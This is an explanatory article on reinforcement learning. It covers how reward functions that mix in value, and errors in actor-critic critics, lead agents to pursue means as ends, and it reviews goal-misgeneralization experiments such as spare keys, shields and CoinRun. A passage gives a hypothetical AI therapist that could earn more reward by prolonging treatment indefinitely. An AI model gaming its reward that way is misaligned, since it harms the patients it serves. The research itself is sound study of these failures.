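Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, asked how much value has to be mixed into a reward function before the results become bad. They constructed an environment in which a small amount leads to the worst possible policy, although one might hope it would be harmless, or even useful for encouraging the agent to pass through the same stages as a person doing the task.

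The environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε. It then enters an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 and where it can stay for any number of steps. Moving on takes it to a terminal state with a large reward M. ("Terminal" here refers to a terminal goal, not the end of an episode.) From there the agent always returns to the common state. Performance is the average reward per step over unlimited time, with no discounting.

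Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The best policy moves whenever it can. Each cycle takes about 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state, for a total reward of 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy moves out of the common state and stays in the instrumental state forever, for an average of −1 per step.

Suppose the agent instead learns from a slightly wrong reward function, or proxy, that is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Staying there earns an average proxy reward of 1 per step, while the full cycle earns 21 over 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest the environment allows. The proxy reward for the terminal state is still 20 times higher, but the agent can't collect it often enough to make up the difference.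 Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the instrumental state is enough to make the agent stay.

To say how far a proxy r̂ confuses reward with value, Marklund and colleagues define it as conflating the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it is a weighted average of the true reward r and the optimal value V\*:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

Here c is positive, k is any constant, and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. Rewards are not discounted, so a state's value is the expected total by which its future rewards exceed the long-run average. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal state about 19.8.

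| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Proxy reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The instrumental state has a negative reward but almost as high a value as the terminal state, because an agent there is one step from the large reward. Mixing in 10% of the value raises the state's proxy reward to nearly 1. With these numbers, the agent starts to prefer staying there once β passes about 0.06, so the policy that earns the least true reward can still maximize a proxy that is 94% true reward.

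The paper's first theorem extends this to any degree of conflation. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, only the worst policies maximise the proxy when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For β = 0.1, that means a reward above 900 and a probability below about 0.033. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the example with M = 20 shows.

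Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the environment that make the leak damaging. Some states give high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they give far less reward than average. The depot world with a reward for staying has both properties. The agent can enter the Goal only once per episode, but it can stay at the Depot, which gives no true reward, for any number of steps.

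The result concerns errors in a reward function. The instrumental state's value of 18.6 causes harm only when it is used as reward, and a critic with the same values would not produce the result. In the setting without discounting, the TD error is the reward minus the long-run average reward, plus the change in value. Staying in the instrumental state gives −1 − 0.19 + 0, or about −1.19, because the value does not change. Moving on gives −1 − 0.19 + (19.8 − 18.6), or about 0. An actor that learned from this critic would therefore move on, despite the instrumental state's high value.

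Marklund and colleagues also prove the severe result only for this three-state environment and leave a more general theorem to later work. They acknowledge that few real proxies are likely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The example shows that mixing a small amount of value into the reward can be disastrous, but not how often environments have the properties that make it so.

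### How value gets into a learned reward

Value can enter a reward function deliberately or unintentionally. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains their choices, assuming that people judge each clip by its total reward. If one clip's total exceeds the other's by d, people are assumed to choose it with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

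People may well think about what happens after the clip ends. Suppose one clip shows the agent moving from Start to the Depot, with no reward, and the other shows it moving from Start to the Stall, with a reward of 0.2. Someone who knows that the Goal comes after the Depot would still judge the Depot clip to be worth 0.9. That person might choose the Depot clip with probability σ(0.7), about two times in three. A program that assumes the choice depends only on reward within the clips must conclude that entering the Depot gives 0.7 more reward than entering the Stall.

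The second theorem in the paper generalizes this. Suppose people choose according to the reward within a clip plus the value of its final state, and each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. If the comparisons link all the states, then with enough data the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. The third theorem applies this result to the three-state environment, where the learned reward leads to the worst policy for every ε between 0 and 1 as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01 that bound is about 1.01, so the terminal reward doesn't have to be large. With longer clips, more of the reward falls inside the clip and the program learns a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as bad, judging by the first theorem.

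A real agent had already behaved much like this. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave high reward for reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. Both properties were present, since the agent could complete the level only once, which ended the game, but could return to the top rung any number of times. The agent's persistence is weak evidence on whether its critic turned a means into an end, because the reward it was trained on already made the means an end.

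Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by having them resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer and longer periods. A reward function learned from professional therapists' sessions might assign reward to each short period of resistance. Since a cured patient no longer needs treatment and generates no more reward, the program could earn the most reward by asking for one-minute exercises forever. A provider would presumably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues argue that fixing such goals one at a time could leave the program pursuing another.

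### Advantage mistaken for reward

People who compare clips may judge how well the agent acted rather than where it ended up, and so penalise a clip in which it dawdled even if it finished in a good position. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider people who compare clips by regret, the expected return that the agent's choices gave up. A program built on the assumption that these people are adding up rewards will learn an approximation of the optimal advantage function and use it as a reward function.

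If the approximation were exact, this mistake would not harm the final policy. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is 0, which an agent gets by taking the best action each time. At the Depot, going on would give a reward of 0 and staying would give −0.1. These rewards match the earlier table of shaped rewards, and Knox and colleagues make the same connection to potential-based shaping. Using advantages as rewards also has the same weakness as using any reward that depends on the action, because the advantages describe one particular environment.

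But comparisons between clips of equal length determine the learned reward function only up to an added constant. If 0.15 were added to the reward for every step, both clips' totals would rise equally, and the new function would explain people's choices just as well. The agent would then get 0.15 for going to the Goal and 0.05 for each step at the Depot. Staying forever would be worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which is more than 0.15, so the agent would stay. With no discounting, any positive reward for staying would eventually add up to more than the reward for going.

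Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds without discounting, using simulated choices based on regret. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action it scored highest. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. An agent should never finish if it can find a loop with a positive total reward, and should always finish if every loop has a negative total, whether or not finishing is the best policy. This prediction matched the direction of the difference in 73 of the 75 runs. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

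One partial remedy was to include clips that continued after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gave the program a fixed reference point and brought the highest reward in each state closer to 0. The agents that took the highest-scoring action didn't need the remedy, because they never added the scores up. Adding 0.15 to the scores of both actions at the Depot still leaves "go" 0.1 higher than "stay".

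## How errors in the critic reach the policy

When the critic gave the Depot a value of 50, the mistake cancelled out once the agent had finished its trip. But most training programs use the critic's estimate in place of some of the reward still to come, so a wrong estimate can make a useless action look good. One risk for an agent that gathers resources is that the critic keeps adding value for each extra unit of a resource after more units have stopped helping.

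### A useless second unit of fuel

Suppose the agent reaches the Depot with either 0 or 1 unit of fuel, and so far it has always driven straight on. One unit is enough for the drive to the Goal. With an empty tank, the agent coasts there half the time and otherwise gets stranded. The Depot is therefore worth 0.5 with no fuel and 1.0 with one unit. The critic is linear, which means that its estimate is a constant plus a fixed amount per unit of fuel, and it fits both values exactly:

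V(fuel) = 0.5 + 0.5 × fuel

One day the agent has one unit in the tank and spends a step loading a second. The critic's estimate for two units is 1.5, although no state in this world is worth more than 1. The TD error for loading is

0 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.35

The true advantage of loading the second unit is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, because the second unit only delays the reward. But an actor that learns from the TD error alone will load it more often.

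The critic's values were correct for every state it had trained on, and its slope correctly favors loading the first unit of fuel, which has a TD error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = +0.4. The mistake comes from extending a pattern beyond where it holds. A neural network can learn more complicated patterns than a straight line, but it also outputs a number for amounts of fuel it was never trained on. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, note that practical methods cannot guarantee better predictions outside the batch of experience used for each update.

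### Generalized advantage estimation

The actor would have avoided this mistake by waiting to see what the second unit led to. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, sets how long it waits. GAE adds the later TD errors to the first one, with shrinking weights:

Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1, as in TD(λ), which applies the same idea to value estimates. The sum equals a weighted average of the one-step, two-step and longer advantage estimates, each with λ times the weight of the one before. With λ = 0, only the first TD error counts. With λ = 1, the critic's estimates for intermediate states cancel as before, leaving the return minus its estimate for the starting state.

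If the agent loads the second unit and then drives to the Goal, the second TD error is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The estimated advantage of loading is

0.35 + 0.9λ × (−0.5) = 0.35 − 0.45λ

This turns negative once λ is above about 0.78, and reaches the true advantage of −0.1 at λ = 1.

A high λ gives less protection when the negative error comes later. Suppose the tank is large and the agent loads five extra units before it leaves. The critic's line reaches 3.5 at six units, so every load looks worthwhile at the time, and the large negative error comes only at the end.

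| λ | Estimate for the first load, one extra unit | Estimate for the first load, five extra units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.514 |
| 0.9 | −0.055 | 0.056 |
| 0.95 | −0.078 | −0.148 |
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.410 |

At λ = 0.9, the actor learns not to load one extra unit, but it still gets a small push towards loading if it goes on to load five.

Nothing in this world is random, so λ = 1 has no drawback here. Where returns vary from one attempt to the next, a lower λ makes the updates less noisy. Schulman and colleagues found that a λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and teaching two-legged and four-legged robots to walk. They describe the bias at λ = 0 as "prohibitively large". They also note that if the aim is to maximise undiscounted reward, a γ below 1 biases the actor's updates however good the critic is,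 whereas a λ below 1 biases them only when the critic is wrong. According to the Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Actor Critic Methods*, the value estimate is always wrong.

### When experience corrects the critic, and when it doesn't

A trip with two units pushes the actor in the wrong direction, but it also provides evidence that the critic's estimate is too high. When the agent leaves with two units and gets a reward of 1, the error of −0.5 lowers V(2). If the critic can adjust V(2) separately, as a table can, a step size of 0.5 lowers it from 1.5 to 1.25, 1.125 and then 1.0625 over three such trips. As long as ordinary trips keep the value of having one unit at 1, the TD error for loading falls from 0.35 to 0.125, 0.0125 and then −0.044. With λ = 0, the actor therefore gets three updates in the wrong direction before the first correct one.

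A linear critic can't fit all three values, because no straight line passes through 0.5, 1 and 1. If the agent leaves equally often with each amount of fuel, the best-fitting line gives about 0.58, 0.83 and 1.08. All three estimates are wrong, but the actor still correctly learns to leave with one unit instead of loading a second, because loading has an estimated value of 0.9 × 1.08, or about 0.975, and leaving brings 1.

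The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues update the actor before refitting the critic. If they refitted the critic first and it fit the new batch perfectly, every TD error would be 0 and the actor would learn nothing from that batch. But updating the actor first means that when the agent reaches a new state, the actor learns from a value estimate the critic made before training on any data from that state.

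If the agent never loads a second unit, V(2) is never corrected, but this kind of actor–critic method doesn't use it either. The error harms the policy when the agent reaches the state and the record stops there, as in a rollout that ends at the Depot. If every rollout ended just after the agent loaded the second unit, the actor would keep learning from the 1.5, and the critic would never train on a departure with two units.

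Training may also end too early, after only the first few misleading updates. The actor then keeps its raised probability of loading, even if updates from a better critic would have lowered it.

The habit can persist after the critic's error is corrected. Suppose the actor now always loads a second unit, and the critic has learned that having two units is worth 1. Under this policy, having one unit is worth 0.9, so the advantage of loading is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Every estimate is now correct for this policy, and nothing discourages the useless load. As in the sufficiency test, the agent has to try leaving with one unit to discover that this is better.

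### Actors that climb the critic's estimates

So far, the estimate for two units has affected the actor only when the agent loaded two units. Some methods don't have this restriction. DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as how far to turn a wheel, trains a critic of action values, Q(s, a). Marchesini and Amato describe how it then adjusts the actor to maximise the critic's estimate for the action the actor would choose. The actor follows the slope of Q uphill, even into regions the agent has never visited.

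Suppose the agent arrives at the Depot empty, and in a single action loads some amount x, up to 3 units, and drives off. It has tried only amounts between 0 and 1, where the return averages 0.5 + 0.5x. A linear critic fits this perfectly and has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, so the actor raises x until the tank is full. At 3 units, the critic estimates a return of 2, but the true return is 1. If the agent keeps collecting experience, it will soon drive off with slightly more than one unit and find that the extra adds nothing, which flattens the critic's slope. An agent that learns from a fixed record of past trips doesn't get this correction.

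*SMAC* (2026), a paper on agents that train on a fixed record before learning from live experience, gives the general condition that the critic must be accurate at the states and actions where the policy uses it during learning. Otherwise, training can steer the policy towards bad actions whose value the critic estimates wrongly. Schulman and colleagues preferred a critic that estimates the value of states, partly because an estimate built on Q resembles GAE with λ = 0, which leaves no λ to raise to reduce the bias from critic errors. They acknowledged that others had made Q-based methods work with careful tuning, though on problems with fewer dimensions.

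Choosing the highest estimate also causes a bias of its own, even when the individual estimates are right on average. Suppose the Depot has two exits, each worth exactly 1, and the critic's estimate for each is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal chance. At least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the higher of the two averages

0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1

Q-learning uses this maximum in its target and so overestimates the Depot by 0.1. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states.

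The bias grows with the number of exits, to 0.15 with three and 0.175 with four. A state with many exits can therefore get a higher estimate than a state with one, even when all the exits are worth the same. Having more exits actually benefits the agent only when their outcomes differ in reward.

The usual remedy is to keep two independent estimates. In double Q-learning, one estimate picks the exit and the other supplies its value. Because the second estimate's errors did not affect the choice, the result in this example averages exactly 1. TD3, a refinement of DDPG that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, also trains two critics but uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. If one critic picks the exit, the average here is 0.95, a small underestimate. Marchesini and Amato add that TD3 updates the actor less often, which gives the critics more time to improve between actor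 updates.

### Features the actor and critic share

The actor and the critic can also affect each other through shared layers, apart from any value estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some implementations give them separate networks, while others use a shared trunk with a separate output for each. The trunk turns the raw state into features that both outputs use, so an update for the critic also changes the actor's input.

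Suppose the trunk has a single feature, h = w × fuel, with w = 1. The critic's estimate is 0.5 + 0.5h, and the actor loads more fuel with probability σ(2h). With one unit in the tank, the estimate is 1 and the probability of loading is σ(2), or 88%. Then the reward at the Goal rises from 1 to 2. One unit is still enough, so there is no reason to load more. But the critic's error is now 1, and the resulting update changes every parameter behind its estimate, including w. With a step size of 0.4, w rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of loading becomes σ(2.4), or 92%.

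The actor's output has changed although no advantage estimate favoured loading. The direction of the change depends on how the actor uses the feature. If its probability of loading had been σ(−2h), the same update would have lowered it from 12% to 8%. A shared trunk therefore lets the critic's updates change the actor's output in directions that have little to do with which action is better. It does not systematically make the actor favour states the critic values highly, and the actor's own updates may later undo the change.

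Sharing a network can also help, because features that predict reward are often useful for choosing actions. Schulman and colleagues trained separate networks but called a shared one an "enticing possibility" that might speed up learning. But the two outputs don't need quite the same information. The critic has to distinguish a Goal with a reward of 1 from one with a reward of 2, while an actor with one unit of fuel should leave in both cases.

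### Baselines that change which policy results

A critic's error about the agent's current state can affect the policy that training produces, even though that state's value serves only as a baseline and so doesn't change the average update. That average is over actions drawn from a fixed policy. In training, each update changes the policy and therefore the actions the agent tries next, so the later updates that would have balanced an unlucky early one may never happen.

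The choice at Start between the Depot road, with a return of 0.9, and the Stall, with 0.2, shows how this happens. Suppose the actor keeps a score for each road and takes the Depot road with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the Depot road's score minus the Stall's. The gap starts at 0, so the actor is equally likely to take either road. The natural policy gradient, a common variant of the method, changes the chosen road's score by the return minus the baseline, divided by the probability of choosing that road. With a step size of 1, the gap changes as follows.

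| Baseline at Start | After taking the Depot road | After going to the Stall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| 0 | +1.8 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| −1 | +3.8 | −2.4 | +0.7 |

With a baseline of 0.5, either choice makes the Depot road more likely, but with a baseline of −1, whichever road the agent takes first becomes much more likely. One trip to the Stall then cuts the chance of taking the Depot road from 50% to about 8%.

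Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They tested it on a problem with one state and three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. To rule out noise as the explanation, they compared two baselines that make the updates equally noisy, one 0.5 above the least noisy baseline and one 0.5 below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled on the action with reward 0.7. Some runs with the least noisy baseline also failed to reach the best action, and they proved that this baseline can lead to a permanently worse policy where a noisier one always leads to the best policy.

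In an even simpler problem, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the policy got stuck on the zero-reward action in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials at three increasing step sizes, with 100 trials at each. Similar behaviour appeared on a ten-by-ten grid with four rooms, where two nearby rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest held a goal worth 1. Lower baselines made the policy settle sooner, often on a worse route, and with the lowest baseline the agent ended up reaching no goal. With higher baselines the agent earned more, but its policy did not fully converge to the best one.

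*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with suitable step sizes, a policy gradient method converges to the best policy if it uses the state's true value as the baseline, but can fail without a baseline. The true value keeps the updates from being too aggressive, so no action's probability vanishes too quickly. The noise in the updates has no upper limit with or without the baseline. A learned critic only approximates the true value, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

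An overestimate can have opposite effects depending on which state the critic overrates. Overrating the state an agent is about to enter makes the agent more likely to move into it. Overrating the agent's current state makes its actions there seem worse than expected, so it tries other actions for longer. Underrating the current state makes its actions seem better than expected, so the agent commits early, perhaps to gathering a resource it tried first.

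### Updates that push a policy to the extreme

Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn object to the advantage update itself, even where it finds the best action. If one action gives a reward of 10 and another gives 11, training leads to a policy that always chooses the second, although the difference is small. They argue that a reward should provide only limited reinforcement, and that the ordinary update lets the same reward strengthen an action indefinitely.

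In one example, the value estimate jumps to the latest reward, which is 1 for one action and 0.5 for another. After the worse action, the estimate drops to 0.5. The next time the policy takes the better action, the reward exceeds the estimate, so the update makes that action more likely again, and this cycle can repeat forever.

Their alternative, the action-conditioned TD error, compares the outcome with the estimate for the action taken instead of the estimate for the state:

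r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

Once the critic predicts an action's outcome correctly, this error is 0 and the action gets no further reinforcement. In a table with equal starting scores, each action's score rises by its reward and then stops, so rewards of 10 and 11 lead to probabilities of 27% and 73%. The same rule at Start would send the agent down the Depot road about two-thirds of the time, giving an average return of 0.67 instead of 0.9.

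Einhorn tested the idea on a very small language-model-style network that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned to alternate every time. With the new update, the network alternated more than 90% of the time at first, but the average over ten trials drifted down to around 70%. As Turner had predicted, it did not settle on a single strategy, but it may have been drifting towards choosing at random. The results also varied between trials and with small changes to the algorithm.

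Opponents of the proposal replied that the advantage itself is sound and that the estimate oscillates because the learning rate never shrinks. They thought the main problem was too little exploration, which bonuses for varied behaviour address directly. They also pointed out that an agent should almost always take the better option once it knows which one that is. Turner answered that the advantage can keep shifting because it depends on the current policy. He added that he sees reward as a way to shape how a network makes decisions rather than as a label for the best action.

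The objection about oscillation is correct, because the extreme policy appears even with a perfect critic. If the agent chooses 11 over 10 with probability p, the state's value is 10 + p, and the advantage of choosing 11 is 1 − p. This advantage stays positive until p reaches 1, so training with an exact critic keeps raising p towards 1. But the same result also supports Turner and Einhorn's main claim. After enough training, an actor may take the Depot road 99.9% of the time whether that road is better by 0.7 or by 0.01. A strong tendency to visit a state is therefore poor evidence that the critic valued it much more highly than the alternatives.

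### How accurate deep critics are

The size of these effects depends on how wrong critics usually are. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined agents that controlled simulated robots. The critics closely matched their training targets, even on new data, but on a two-legged walking task their estimates were off from the true values by about 50%. Each target combined the critic's previous estimate with an estimated advantage, so a critic could match the target without matching the return.

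Even these critics reduced the noise in the updates somewhat, though much less than the true values would have. Agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Ilyas and colleagues also found that updates from the usual 2,000 or so steps of experience often pointed in directions only weakly related to the true gradient. The agents still improved, so an actor can learn a good deal from an inaccurate critic.

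Marchesini and Amato tested whether a better critic leads to a better policy. At regular intervals, their method makes copies of the critic, changes some slightly and others a lot, and keeps whichever version has the lowest error on recent experience, without any additional interaction with the environment. Across PPO, DDPG and TD3, with 25 runs of each on simulated robots, they report more accurate value predictions, less noisy updates and higher returns. Because the method changes only the critic, this is fairly direct evidence that the critic's errors affect the policy. They measured how well the policies performed, but did not check whether the weaker ones tended to seek particular states that the critic overvalued.

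Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, distinguish two interpretations of the TD error. The explicit error, δ, is the target minus the estimate. The implicit error is the change that the update makes to the estimate, divided by the step size. The two are equal when values are stored in a table, but in a linear critic the implicit error is the explicit error multiplied by the sum of the squared features. Neural networks and updates on batches of experience can increase the difference. In experiments on balancing a pendulum and on the Atari game Breakout, the difference was larger for more complex networks and shrank as learning stabilized.

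Rojas and Lee then used the implicit error as the advantage in A2C, an actor–critic method, and got slightly better results on a simulated running robot over eight runs. They argue that it is a reasonable substitute because it has the right sign, positive when an outcome beats the estimate and negative when it falls short. But the sign can be wrong if the critic is wrong. The linear fuel critic has two features, a constant 1 and the amount of fuel, so with one unit in the tank the sum of their squares is 2. The implicit error for loading the useless second unit is therefore 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, which pushes the actor in the same wrong direction twice as hard.

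## What policies trained with a critic go on to pursue

In the fuel examples, an actor could learn to load fuel it didn't need and keep doing so after the critic's estimates were right. Researchers have looked for similar behaviour in trained agents by teaching them a game in which an object is useful, then changing the game so that the object is no longer useful.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. An agent that crosses a maze smoothly but ends up in the wrong place has kept its skills and is using them to pursue a different goal, whereas an agent that gets stuck against a wall has lost a skill.

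They trained their agents with PPO, the actor–critic method from the Crafter experiment, on modified arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Each agent usually trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Its network chose each action using only the current screen.

### Keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and gives a reward. Picking up a key gives no reward, so a key has the same role as the Depot.

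Chests outnumbered keys two to one in the training levels, and the ratio was reversed in the test levels. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left chests unopened.

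The test was whether the agents would stop collecting keys once they had enough to open every chest, and they kept collecting. Suppose a training level has 5 keys and 10 chests. Every key opens a chest, so each key is worth nearly a full reward. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, the first 5 keys are worth as much as before and the other 5 are worth nothing. A policy of fetching every key and opening chests along the way does well in the training level but wastes time in the test level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting may have been easier to learn because it succeeds more often than chest opening.

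They did not examine the critic in this game. It may have overrated spare keys, as the linear critic overrated the second unit of fuel, but the behaviour alone doesn't show this.

### Past the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

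In one maze experiment, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. These results show that when several features always accompany reward, training may not determine which of them the policy follows. They don't directly concern intermediate states, because neither the corner nor the colour is a means to the reward.

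The researchers compared the CoinRun critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This had caused no errors in training, because the coin was always at the end.

They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, and lower on the other side. An actor seeking the states that the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

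How the actor and critic learned helps explain the difference. Neither had experienced the far side of the wall in training. Moving right was nearly always a good choice there, so the actor could do well without taking the wall into account. The critic had to predict how likely the agent was to get the coin, and being near the wall was a good sign.

If the agent had still been learning, the critic would have discouraged it from going through the wall. Suppose the critic's estimate was 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the TD error for passing through would be 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3. But once training has ended, that error no longer changes the agent's behaviour.

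A policy therefore does not necessarily pursue the states its critic rates highly. This evidence comes from one game, and other actors and critics may match more closely, but it shows that the critic alone is not enough to establish a policy's goals.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested another object that never gave reward. On a 14-by-14 grid, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. A shield can therefore prevent a loss as large as the reward for an apple, but only while there are monsters. The best policy is to focus on shields until the monsters are gone, and then on apples.

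Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200. All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time their performance had levelled off. The researchers then tested eight agents of each kind on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

In the first 25 steps of an episode, monsters were nearly always present, so an agent that always preferred shields would earn about as much reward as one that preferred them only when there were monsters. Later, the agents had often destroyed every monster, but those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. They did not ignore apples completely, so their behaviour fell between the two policies.

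The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. Every agent could see the whole grid, so the 25-step agents had the information they needed but lacked practice on a grid without monsters.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know in advance, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order showed the way, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent kept following and losing reward, even though it could observe its own past rewards and would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still.

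### How much practice it takes

The shield experiment suggests that enough experience of useless objects would stop an agent collecting them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this experience an agent needs in a simplified Keys and Chests. Ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers mixed test-type levels into training, in shares from 0.001% to 10%, and trained each agent for 400 million steps.

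When the program drew training levels at random in these proportions, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the levels had spare keys. The evidence is their return on the test levels and the average number of keys they carried. No agent could use more than three keys in a test level, so carrying more suggests it was overcollecting. The same agents did well on ordinary levels, so they had learned the game.

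Collecting spare keys lowers the return very little, so a share of 10% is less surprising than it may seem. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that spends 30 extra steps on spare keys before opening any chests loses about 3% of its return in that level, because 0.999³⁰ is about 0.97. If 1% of levels have spare keys, the habit reduces the average return by about 0.03%. The loss can be larger if the agent runs out of time, since an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

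Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that returns range from 0 to 1 and that training stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If at most a fraction ε of levels penalize pursuing the wrong goal, training may stop at a policy that pursues it in every level. Such a policy loses at most 1 in each level that penalizes it, so its average loss is at most ε. The proof does not show that this outcome is likely.

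One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. If an agent collects useless keys, levels with spare keys have high regret, so the program selects them more often. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of levels.

The practical results depended on how the program estimated regret. The ACCEL method stores levels with high regret and makes altered copies of them. The researchers first gave it the exact best return for each level, calculated by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The agents then generalized well at every nonzero share tested, including one level in 100,000.

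When ACCEL instead used the highest return an agent had achieved so far in a level as its estimate of the best return, it did worse than random selection. Agents rarely do well by chance where chests are scarce, so this estimate is too low and ACCEL underestimates the regret. The training method can therefore remove the unnecessary key collecting only if it can detect that a better policy exists.

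### Goals or crude habits

These experiments resemble the four tests described earlier, but none of them is an exact match.

| Case | What stopped being useful | Closest test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | keys beyond the number of chests | sufficiency | collected them anyway |
| Shields, 25-step training | every shield, once the monsters had gone | devaluation | kept collecting, though less than it might have |
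| Shields, 100-step training | every shield, once the monsters had gone | devaluation | largely stopped seeking them |
| Misleading partner | following the partner | extinction with learning switched off | kept following |

The failures meet the definition of a de facto terminal preference. Whether such a preference counts as a goal depends on how "goal" is defined. Shah and colleagues count a policy as having a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, even if the policy has no internal representation of the goal or desire to achieve it.

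The agents may instead have had only crude habits. A rule such as "go to any key on the screen" would explain the Keys and Chests results without any preference about how many keys to own. The agents that chased the keys in their own inventory fit this explanation particularly well, because reaching that part of the screen would not have given them another key. These networks also had no memory and did not receive their past rewards as input, so while their weights were frozen they could respond only to the number of keys and chests on the screen and could not discover that keys no longer led to reward.

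But a habit of approaching keys is more flexible than a habit of turning left at Start. The mazes varied, and the agents reached the keys wherever the keys were, which meets the earlier standard of following the Depot when it moves. The CoinRun agent's habit of moving right is cruder, because the agent kept moving right even where there was no longer anything to reach.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to separate the two readings. They compare two explanations of a policy's path, τ. In one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and in the other it comes from a "device" that follows a fixed rule linking observations to actions. Averaging over the possible reward functions and the possible rules gives a probability of the path under each explanation. The policy counts as goal-directed if, on average,

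p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

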